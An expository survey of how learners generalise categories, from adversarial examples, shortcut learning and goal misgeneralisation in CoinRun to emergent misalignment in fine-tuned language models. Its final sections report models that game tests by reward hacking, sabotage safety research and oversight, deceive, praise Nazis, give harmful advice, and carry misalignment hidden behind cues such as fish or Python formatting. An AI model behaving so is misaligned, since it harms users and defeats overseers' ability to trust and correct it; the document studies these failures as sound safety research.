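Networks and people classify some pictures differently. In one example, researchers changed the pixels of a photograph of a panda so slightly that nobody could see the difference, and a network that had recognised the panda now classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Such pictures are called *adversarial examples*. Other networks often misclassify the same altered picture too, and even give the same wrong answer, which is evidence against researchers' early assumption that each network had its own random flaws.

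Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found a reason in 2019. They took a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes and altered each picture so that a network would classify it as the next class on the list. An altered picture of a cat, for example, still looked like a cat, but the network classified it as a deer. They labelled this picture "deer", relabelled all the others in the same way, each with its new class, and trained a new network on the result.

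To a person, every label in this collection is wrong. Someone who learned from it would call cats deer and misclassify nearly every unaltered picture. The new network, however, classified about 44 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, which made the visible shapes useless rather than misleading, the figure was about 63 per cent.

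The faint patterns must therefore carry information about which pictures show deer. Ilyas and colleagues called them *non-robust features*, because a tiny change to the picture can reverse them. They also made a collection of pictures with most of these patterns removed. Networks trained on it were harder to fool, but their accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from about 95 to 85 per cent.

Different networks converge on patterns that help them predict but that people find meaningless. Natural selection did not equip us to notice these patterns, and Quine's account of our sense of similarity doesn't show that they are any less projectible than the ones we notice.

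In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner warns against concluding that the patterns must be real features of deer. A pattern can be signal, noise or an *artefact*, which the method of observation produces but which can still be useful for prediction. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was coming from, although there was no streak of light in the scene. Buckner used to cycle through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering between the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine. Although the jagged pattern he saw was not a feature of the forest, it was a perfect sign that he was there on a sunny day.

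He thinks some non-robust features may be like this and others may be like the bird colours that we can't see, which are real. People's failure to recognise a feature doesn't show which kind it is. He suggests two tests. The first is to look for the same feature with many different methods, since an artefact of one method should disappear under another. The second is to intervene and see what else changes. Medicine for the migraine would remove the jagged pattern without changing the trees, whereas changing a real feature should affect other things. Both are good tests, but the first could mislead, because networks of different designs that all learned from photographs could share an artefact of cameras.

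Buckner also describes evidence that people and networks do not classify images so differently. Zhou and Firestone showed people meaningless images that networks had confidently labelled, and asked them to pick the network's label from several options. People did better than chance.

Changing the network's design might bring it closer still. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan (2024) built a classifier that processes each picture at several resolutions at once, from coarse to full detail, and combines predictions from several layers. They reported that it classified well over half of the pictures correctly under a standard set of attacks. The changes needed to fool it also began to make sense to people. For example, to get a cloud classified as a mountain, the attack added a dark outline that made the white of the cloud look like snow.

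The classifier's robustness didn't hold up, although it had looked like strong evidence for the convergent abstraction hypothesis, since human-like categories seemed to depend on a feature of the learner's design. Later in 2024, Jie Zhang and colleagues showed that the design had mostly hidden the classifier's weaknesses. Attackers usually work out which way to nudge each pixel by calculating how the network's answer would change, and the classifier's built-in randomness made this calculation unreliable. When the attacks allowed for the randomness, accuracy on the ten-class pictures fell from 62 per cent to single figures.

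The mountain with its snow still shows that the classifier had learned some features that people recognise. The later attacks suggest that it also kept using features that people don't recognise, which the mountain example doesn't rule out.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Learners may agree on a category because it follows a division in the world or because they share a design or data. Researchers can test this by keeping the world fixed and changing the learners one feature at a time. Agreement should persist as the learners become less alike if the category follows a division that they can all sense, but should fall if the agreement depends on the design or data they shared.

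*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that each learned from text in a single, different language. Every pair of models was more alike than shuffled controls. This shows that the agreement doesn't depend on shared vocabulary or shared documents. But speakers of all these languages have human bodies and human concerns, so the comparison can't separate the structure of the world from the structure of human life.

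The training objective affects how much models agree. Huh and colleagues found that vision models trained to match pictures with captions agreed with language models more than other vision models did. Their agreement fell after further training to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Usama and Chang's result shows that tests of changes in network design need untrained networks as a control.

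The best evidence on whether learners with different senses form the same categories may come from people. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults blind from birth to sort animals by appearance, and compared them with sighted adults. The two groups largely agreed about size, shape and the texture of skin or fur, but not about colour. This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance from descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest of these properties to put into words. The blind participants seemed instead to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was, judging bats to have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

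A projectible category should work this way. Someone who has never seen a bat can infer a good deal about its fur from knowing what kind of animal it is, but colour varies too much within most kinds to be inferred the same way. Still, the blind participants had learned the kinds from a language they share with sighted people.

A cleaner experiment would also remove human selection by running automatic cameras and sonar recorders in the same forest for a year. Researchers could train one network on the pictures and another on the echoes, then test whether both networks group the same trees and animals together, and whether they agree more than untrained copies do. They could also reverse the design by training identical networks in simulated worlds that differ in which properties go together. If the networks formed the same categories in every world, those categories would have to come from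 the networks.

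## What a learner extends when features that went together come apart

The simplest world for such an experiment has just two properties that always go together. Suppose a network learns from 1,000 images, 500 of blue eggs labelled "in" and 500 of red cubes labelled "out". The teacher may have shape in mind, or colour, or some combination. If every object is an egg or a cube, and blue or red, four categories fit all the labels:

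| Category | Blue egg | Red cube | Blue cube | Red egg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | in | out | out | in |
| Blue things | in | out | in | out |
| Things that are blue and eggs | in | out | out | out |
| Things that are blue or eggs | in | out | in | in |

The four concepts disagree only about blue cubes and red eggs, which the learner hasn't seen, so another thousand blue eggs and red cubes wouldn't rule out any of them. If the teacher meant eggs, colour is a *proxy feature*, one that accompanied the intended feature in training but may not later. The two separate when there is a *distribution shift*, meaning that the learner now meets situations that differ from those in training, such as a delivery of blue cubes.

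Suppose we add 20 mismatched images, ten blue cubes and ten red eggs, all labelled by shape. "Eggs" is now the only rule that fits all 1,020 labels. But the colour rule is wrong on only 20 images, just under 2 per cent, and the two combined rules are wrong on ten each, so engineers who stop training at 98 per cent accuracy could end up with any of the four rules.

The 20 mismatched images are still very strong evidence that the rule is shape. Suppose each label has a 1 in 50 chance of being wrong. If the rule were colour, the errors would have to include all 20 mismatched images and none of the other 1,000. The labels are therefore 49²⁰ (a 34-digit number) times as probable under the shape rule as under the colour rule. But a learner that aims only for a low error rate gains little by using this evidence.

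Variation in the environment determines which categories the examples can distinguish. When the examples can't distinguish between categories, the learner's bias determines which one it extends. If cases with mismatched features are rare, bias can also determine whether the learner uses them.

### Which feature a network picks

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues ran the egg-and-cube design on real networks. In their training images of simple shapes, colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. The test images mixed these features freely, so each network's answers showed which feature it had used.

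Networks of three designs all relied on colour nearly 100 per cent of the time. Two of the designs did no better than chance on any other feature. Ten runs from different starting weights gave nearly the same order of preference, and with colour left out, the networks relied on size instead. The researchers attribute this to the bias towards simple categories, since colour takes the least information to describe.

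The pattern was less clear in photographs of faces. The networks relied most on ethnicity, followed by gender and age, but these three together couldn't account for their accuracy. The networks were probably also using a feature the researchers hadn't listed.

Even a few contrary cases can change which features a network uses. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that a network relied more on a low-level feature than on an equally informative, more abstract one. After the researchers added false patterns to the low-level feature, the network used the abstract one too.

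When shape and texture conflict, people and neural networks often classify objects differently. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes experiments that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People classified these pictures almost entirely by shape. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had a texture bias of 57 to 83 per cent, depending on their design.

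### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. The standard test measures how well the trained network classifies a random part of the data that was set aside. If the data contain only blue eggs and red cubes, the part set aside will too, so the colour rule will classify every object in it correctly.

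Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: the object's shape, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A plain network learned the position rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that people would go by shape. A convolutional network couldn't have learned the position rule, because it treats a pattern as the same wherever it appears.

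Shortcuts also turn up by accident. Networks that recognise cows on grass can fail when the cow is on a beach. One network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. Geirhos and colleagues describe a shortcut in rats, which seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint.

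The best-known example is a classifier that learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the signs that AI systems may have concepts very unlike ours, although the researchers who built it wanted a bad classifier. They picked 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). On 60 further pictures, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

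The experiment tested whether people would notice that the classifier was relying on snow. They looked at ten of its answers, including two mistakes, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. More than a third still trusted the classifier until they saw which parts of the pictures it was using. The wolf case therefore shows that a classifier can rely on snow when its examples allow it, and that people easily miss this. The pneumonia network is better evidence that classifiers learn to rely on such features when nobody intends it.

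### The coin at the end of the level

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Several goals can fit the rewards the agent received in training, just as several categories can fit a set of labels.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward on all 100,000 levels. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

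They called this *goal misgeneralisation*: an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. To distinguish it from incompetence, they asked whether the agent's path was better explained as the pursuit of some goal or as a fixed set of responses to what it observed. They tested this on paths across a small grid. They estimated the probability that the agent was pursuing a goal as 0.9999 when its path led competently to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when it wandered at random until it met a familiar route.

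The definition also requires that the agent earn a low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition doesn't formally say what counts as low. Whether the agent has failed also depends on what its designers wanted. An agent that runs past the coin would have succeeded if they had wanted it to finish the level.

Success rates in CoinRun are easy to misread, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained a similar agent while developing a remedy. It collected 59.13 per cent of the randomly placed coins, while a crude program that only moved right collected 55.50 per cent. The agent's small advantage may have come entirely from avoiding monsters and holes.

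The training levels also fit goals other than "get the coin" and "get to the end". One part of the agent chose its actions, and another estimated how much reward to expect. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable and observed both parts. The estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. The part that estimated reward had apparently learned "get to the wall" and the part that chose actions had learned "go right", though both had trained on the same levels.

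None of these experiments shows that the agent overlooked evidence in its training, because the coin was always at the end and the training examples fit both goals. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, about the same share as the 20 mismatched images, the agent ran past the coin in far fewer levels.

The training levels may not need to put the coin in every position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found them throughout the level. But Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a small region around the corner, the agent kept relying on position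 until the region was quite large, even though some training mazes now had the cheese outside the corner.

### Yellow, lines and the red channel

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Neither the agent nor a person with the same experience could have told from the training mazes whether yellow things or lines earned the reward.

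Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more complicated explanation for this apparent preference for colour over shape. The agent saw a shrunken version of the picture, in which lines disappeared about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The researchers redrew the objects to remove this difference, simplified the maze and trained over 1,000 agents. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line.

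The reason is that the agent received colours as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that had learned to look for the line in the red grid would find a yellow gem there but not a green line, while an agent that used the green grid could find both. Which grid an agent relied on was largely chance. On a black background, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, although they differed only in the random seed, the number that set their starting weights and training levels.

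The agents had therefore learned something closer to "bright in the red grid" than to "yellow" or "line" in the ordinary sense, and hardly anyone would have listed that concept as a candidate. The choice of grid accounted for only about half of the variation in the agents' preferences. Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, just one was both highly capable and strongly drawn to a white gem over a yellow line.

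In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ask whether an agent's choices can be predicted from its training. They trained 108 agents to find objects with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most agents trained on one object and then another, much as companies train language models in several stages. Each agent then chose between the objects in 276 pairs, many of which included colours or shapes it had never seen.

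The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would choose the object with the higher score. This was right for about 90 per cent of the pairs they hadn't used to work out the scores, though training hadn't required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects. Shape usually affected the choice more than colour did, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. Which feature the agents favour evidently depends on the particular shapes, colours and training, so neither result shows that networks in general favour shape or colour.

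What an agent learned in its first stage also persisted. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model, in which an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its features, and training adjusts these until the goal object reaches some fixed value, say 100. Suppose that all features are equally easy to learn and start at zero. Training on a red cross then gives 50 to red and 50 to cross. If the next goal is a red ring, red already supplies 50, so training has to add only another 50, divided equally between red and ring:

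| | Red | Cross | Ring | Red cross | Red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on the red cross | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| After training on the red ring | 75 | 50 | 25 | 125 | 100 |

Red has grown stronger, leaving the agent less to learn about ring, as also happened in the experiments. In this example, the agent would even choose the red cross over the red ring, its latest goal. In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and one feature can affect the value of another. After fitting the model only to agents with one stage of training, Brown and Young could predict the choices of agents with two.

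Predicting what an agent will extend is an advance on collecting examples of failure. But the experiments used one type of network in one type of maze and trained each agent with a single random seed. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, changing only the seed could reverse a preference, so the predictions may be more reliable for the average agent than for any particular one.

### How many mismatched cases are enough

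Training on more varied examples can help, but it isn't always enough. In CoinRun, varying 2 per cent of the examples made a large difference. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show the limits of this remedy in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if a learner can lose reward there by pursuing the proxy goal. Such levels are like the mismatched images of eggs and cubes.

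Their first theorem generalizes the argument about the 20 images. Suppose that rewards per level run from 0 to 1 and that a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training rarely finds the best agent. If it can stop at any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, then it can stop at the agent that pursues the proxy. This outcome is possible but not guaranteed, because it depends on the learner's bias.

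They then varied the share of distinguishing levels in three simple games:

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | about 10% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |

When the cheese was away from the corner in 1 per cent of the corner game's training levels, the agent had evidence that the cheese mattered but still learned to go to the corner. The yellow-line failure was different because the agent had no such evidence. Engineers can correct the corner-game failure without adding information, by giving the rare levels more weight in training.

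Abdel Sadek and colleagues use *regret*, the gap between the reward an agent earns on a level and the most it could have earned. Their method minimises regret on the levels where it is worst, instead of minimising the average as ordinary training does. This helps with the colour rule for eggs and cubes, which is wrong on under 2 per cent of the images but on all of the mismatched ones. A trainer who keeps choosing the images with the most regret will soon show the learner only mismatched ones. They also prove that an agent within ε of the best on this worst-case measure will be within ε of the best on any mixture of the available levels.

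In practice, a program estimates the agent's regret on many levels, stores those with the highest regret and trains on them repeatedly. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when 1 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version worked in all three games at every share above zero tested, down to one level in 100,000. But it calculated the best possible reward exactly, which is possible only because the games are so simple. When the program had to estimate that reward from the best score so far, one version did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests, because high scores on the distinguishing levels were too rare to learn from.

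The method also assumes that someone can provide the right reward in the distinguishing cases, which means deciding, for example, whether a blue cube belongs to the category. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that designers may have specified the reward badly in precisely these unusual situations. Replaying the worst levels can't help if training includes no distinguishing levels, although a program that edits levels may create some.

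Without that decision, more training on the same examples doesn't help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. This isn't certain, because the learner's bias could happen to favour the right goal.

### Comparing several environments

Another remedy uses the fact that examples often come from more than one place. Suppose two collections of pictures of eggs and cubes have careless labels, which match the shape only 75 per cent of the time in both. Colour matches the label 90 per cent of the time in one collection and 80 per cent in the other. Ordinary training on the combined collections will favour colour, because it is the better predictor. But colour's reliability changes between the collections and shape's doesn't, which suggests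 that colour is the proxy.

In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a method called *invariant risk minimisation*. It looks for a representation of the pictures that makes the same rule for predicting labels the best one in every collection. A representation of colour fails, because the chance that a blue object is "in" is 90 per cent in one collection and 80 per cent in the other. A representation of shape passes, because the corresponding chance for shape is 75 per cent in both.

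They tried it by training networks on coloured pictures of handwritten digits with these same percentages, then testing them on pictures where colour matched the label only 10 per cent of the time. The ordinary network got about 17 per cent right. Theirs got about 67 per cent, close to the 75 per cent that perfect recognition of shape would achieve.

The method works only if the proxy's reliability varies between the collections. If every egg is blue in all of them, colour is as invariant as shape. Similarly, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun's original training, so no way of dividing up the levels would separate the two.

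The method can fail even when the environments vary. Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski proved in 2021 that this can happen even in a simple linear setting unless there are more environments than proxy features. For more flexible models, they constructed a predictor that nearly satisfies the requirement in training but still relies on the proxies in environments that differ enough from the training ones. Real photographs have many possible proxies and usually come from only a few collections.

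Tests on realistic images have also been discouraging. Armstrong and colleagues cite a comparison by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation, in which methods for coping with new environments hardly did better than ordinary training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant features might reduce goal misgeneralisation, but didn't test this. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) write in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that theory offers no general guarantees about data that differ from the training data.

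### Asking which category is meant

Each of these methods produces a single category. A learner could instead keep several categories that fit the examples and find out which one the teacher meant. Armstrong and colleagues call their version of this *concept extrapolation*, the extension of learned concepts to new environments.

Unlabelled examples from the new environment can help generate the candidates. Armstrong and colleagues describe an existing method that trains a network with several outputs. All the outputs must fit the labelled examples, but the training penalises mutual information between their answers on the unlabelled ones. Given unlabelled blue cubes and red eggs, one output might classify by shape and another by colour.

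Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked at Aligned AI, used a proprietary algorithm on CoinRun. Their agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward, and compared what it saw there with its earlier experience. This produced two hypotheses, corresponding to reaching the end and getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical picture for each. The agent then trained on the new kind of level, rewarding itself according to the chosen hypothesis.

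The developers report these results:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Agent that pursues both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Agent that pursues the hypothesis a person chose | 71.70% |

They describe the last result as a fourfold improvement, because their agent beats the crude program by 16.2 percentage points and the standard agent beats it by only 3.6. But their agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Their agents also trained on levels of the new kind, which the standard agent didn't, so part of the gain may come from this extra practice. Outsiders can't easily check this because the algorithm is proprietary.

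Still, asking a person to choose works in the case where the other remedies fail. The original training levels couldn't show whether the coin or the end of the level mattered, and a person settled this with a single choice. The agent that pursued both hypotheses didn't need that choice, but only because it could pick up the coin and then run to the end. A classifier can't satisfy both hypotheses about a blue cube, because it has to either include the cube in the category or exclude it.

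The number of questions a learner needs to ask depends on how many kinds of case the examples leave open. For the eggs and cubes, two answers are enough, one about blue cubes and one about red eggs. The learner with ten attributes and 50 labels still had 974 objects open, and without a smaller candidate set it would have to ask about every one. Asking also works only if the pictures show the difference that matters. Someone who saw the maze agents choose between a yellow gem and a red line would have concluded that the agents were following colour, and might not have thought to try a green line.

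## What language models extend from narrow training

The maze agents began with random weights, so everything they learned about gems and lines came from the mazes. By contrast, developers first train a large language model to predict an enormous amount of text, then train it further on a much smaller set of examples, a step called *fine-tuning*. When fine-tuning begins, the model already represents gems, lines, tax law, sarcasm and fictional murderers. It hardly needs new categories, and several of those it already has usually fit the examples.

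### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that narrow training in one kind of bad behaviour can lead to bad behaviour on subjects the training never touched. They called this *emergent misalignment*. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, in which the assistant replied with code containing security holes that the users hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. When the researchers asked the model about other subjects, such as how to make a quick buck or which historical figures to invite to dinner, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

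*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, rising to 65 per cent when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble coding tasks.

At least three categories fit the 6,000 replies: code with security holes, replies that secretly harm the person who asked for help, and replies a malicious character would write. All three imply the same kind of reply to every coding request in the training set, but they differ for someone who says he is bored. The first implies nothing about how to answer him, while the third suggests a nasty reply.

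### The same code for a good reason

Betley and colleagues trained two further sets of models as controls. One set learned from secure code written for the same requests and showed no broad misalignment, so coding examples alone did not cause it. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models also showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions.

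The second control is more informative. Both training sets contained the same replies, so the category "code with security holes" fits them equally well and can't explain why they had different effects. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request in the control gives the assistant an innocent reason for writing the code.

A small calculation shows why it could matter whether anyone asked for the insecure code. Suppose a malicious programmer puts a security hole in half of his programs, and an honest one leaves a hole in 1 of every 50 by mistake. Each unrequested hole is then 25 times as probable if the programmer is malicious, and five in a row are nearly 10 million times as probable (25⁵). But if a teacher asks for a program with a hole, both programmers will supply one, so the hole is no evidence of malice. Nobody has shown that fine-tuning performs this calculation, but it points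 to the same category as the experiments.

Later tests found some misalignment in the control as well. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they added remarks about preparing materials for a class around the same questions, 7.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent of GPT-4o's. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the requested code still write insecure code about as often as those trained on the original examples, and that mentioning a cybersecurity class makes a small fraction of their answers misaligned. Giving the code a legitimate purpose seems to have prevented most of the misalignment from spreading, though it left some in GPT-4.1 that appears only when the prompt resembles the training examples.

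### A type of character

The most developed explanation is that the model extends a type of character rather than a type of code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

They first showed that broad misalignment doesn't require training on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Every subject produced broad misalignment. When asked for ways to get money fast, a copy trained only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and correct answers caused none.

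Next they looked for what had changed inside the model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, in this case 2.1 million, only a few of which are active at once. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether its answers became misaligned, and ten stood out.

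The strongest of these was most active on passages where morally dubious characters speak, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model answer like a comic-book villain, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The increase in this feature's activation was enough alone to distinguish every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

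A third piece of evidence comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. After training that rewarded insecure code or bad advice, these models sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" in their reasoning, whereas the original model tended to mention its role as ChatGPT.

The steering experiments are good evidence that these features affect the answers, because when the researchers changed the features, the answers changed too. They are weaker evidence for a single evil character. Several of the ten features were related to sarcasm, and different training sets produced different mixtures of features. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a wish for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave advice that would hurt the user. "Toxic persona" is also a label that people chose after reading the passages.

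Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. To find where the characters came from, they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

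### Why the broad category wins

A thoroughly malicious assistant and one who is honest about everything except code would both have written the 6,000 replies, so the learner's preference for the malicious character must come from its own bias.

The category may come from characters in the earlier training text. Fiction and the web contain many people who are bad in several ways at once, and very few who are kind and truthful but sabotage other people's software. A model that already represents the first type can fit the training examples by strengthening that representation. To fit them with the second type, it would have to learn an exception, which is the same disadvantage that "powers of two except 32" had.

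Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite work by Anna Soligo and colleagues in which general misalignment was much easier to reach than narrow misalignment. Zhang's team fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice several times, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time, in the hope that some runs would learn the advice without the broad misalignment. None clearly did. On sets of at least 200 questions, runs that had learned the examples better never scored more than about 5 points higher for good behaviour on a 100-point scale. The team varied only the training schedule, so this doesn't rule out other methods.

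### Permission to cheat

Insecure code is an artificial example, since no developer wants to train on it, but *reward hacking* arises in ordinary training. A model rewarded when its program passes tests may find a loophole, such as ending the program before any tests run.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models which learned to exploit such loopholes also became misaligned in other ways. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that these included cooperating with malicious actors, sabotaging AI safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. The Anthropic researchers then stated in the training instructions that reward hacking was acceptable. The models still cheated on the tests, but Dubiński and colleagues report that the change reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. This technique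 is called *inoculation prompting*.

This is much like the control with the teacher. The model does the same thing and earns the same reward with or without the statement. Cheating fits "someone who breaks rules to get what he wants", but when the statement is included, it also fits "someone who does what the instructions allow".

Ordinary safety training was less thorough. It eliminated misalignment in tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model had to act on its own.

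Attempts to replicate the study have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that models had to cheat to pass. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned. Models whose instructions permitted cheating also cheated, but scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from permission in the models they tested. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding problems led to more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment.

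Jose and Stastny also asked whether a developer could give permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in software, and did not change the later instructions. The model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

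One of the tests showed some misalignment before the model learned to cheat, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out. Their explanation is that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. In a further experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did make the cheating models adopt those views. The 56,000 documents may even have strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment, because the two appeared together in them so often. In any case, a model's statements about a category are a poor guide to what it will extend from examples of it.

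### Misalignment behind a cue

The 7.1 per cent in the classroom test was one case of a wider pattern. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were for fish and contained something poisonous, while the rest had no fish and were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a question described someone bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and when the question about making a quick buck specified the maritime industry, 4.3 per cent were.

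Every recipe with fish in the examples was poisonous and none of the others was, so the model had good reason to treat fish differently. It also extended the malice from recipes to ways of making money, though still only when fish was involved, and nothing in the examples supported that extension.

The same thing happened when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When 20 per cent of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time. The rate was 22.3 per cent when the instructions told it to write its answer as a piece of Python text.

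These models have learned a concept structured like grue. Both "harmless" and "harmless except near the sea" fit every answer the models give to the standard questions, so a tester who never mentions the sea can't tell which concept a model has learned.

Inoculation prompting can create such cues too. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained without inoculation on examples that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and it gave his name as its own in 31 per cent of answers. The researchers trained other copies with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of these copies almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. They also claimed to be Hitler in many answers when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters, so the cue was partly the instruction's wording rather than its meaning.

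This setup was harsher than Anthropic's, where the models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues found that both conditions weakened the cues but didn't always remove them. They didn't test full reinforcement learning, so it's unclear how far their warning applies to Anthropic's method.

### Predicting which questions change

Fine-tuning affects the answers to some questions much more than others, even when all the questions give an evil character an opening. This suggests that it does not simply switch the model to such a character. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues partly predicted these differences from how models represented several hundred questions before fine-tuning. Their predictions accounted for roughly 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions in how harmful the answers were afterwards.

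The rest must depend partly on the fine-tuning examples, because the same model goes wrong on different questions after different training. This part of the work used only Alibaba's Qwen models.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the centre of the fine-tuning examples in the original model's representation. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training set, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The original models showed almost no such trend.

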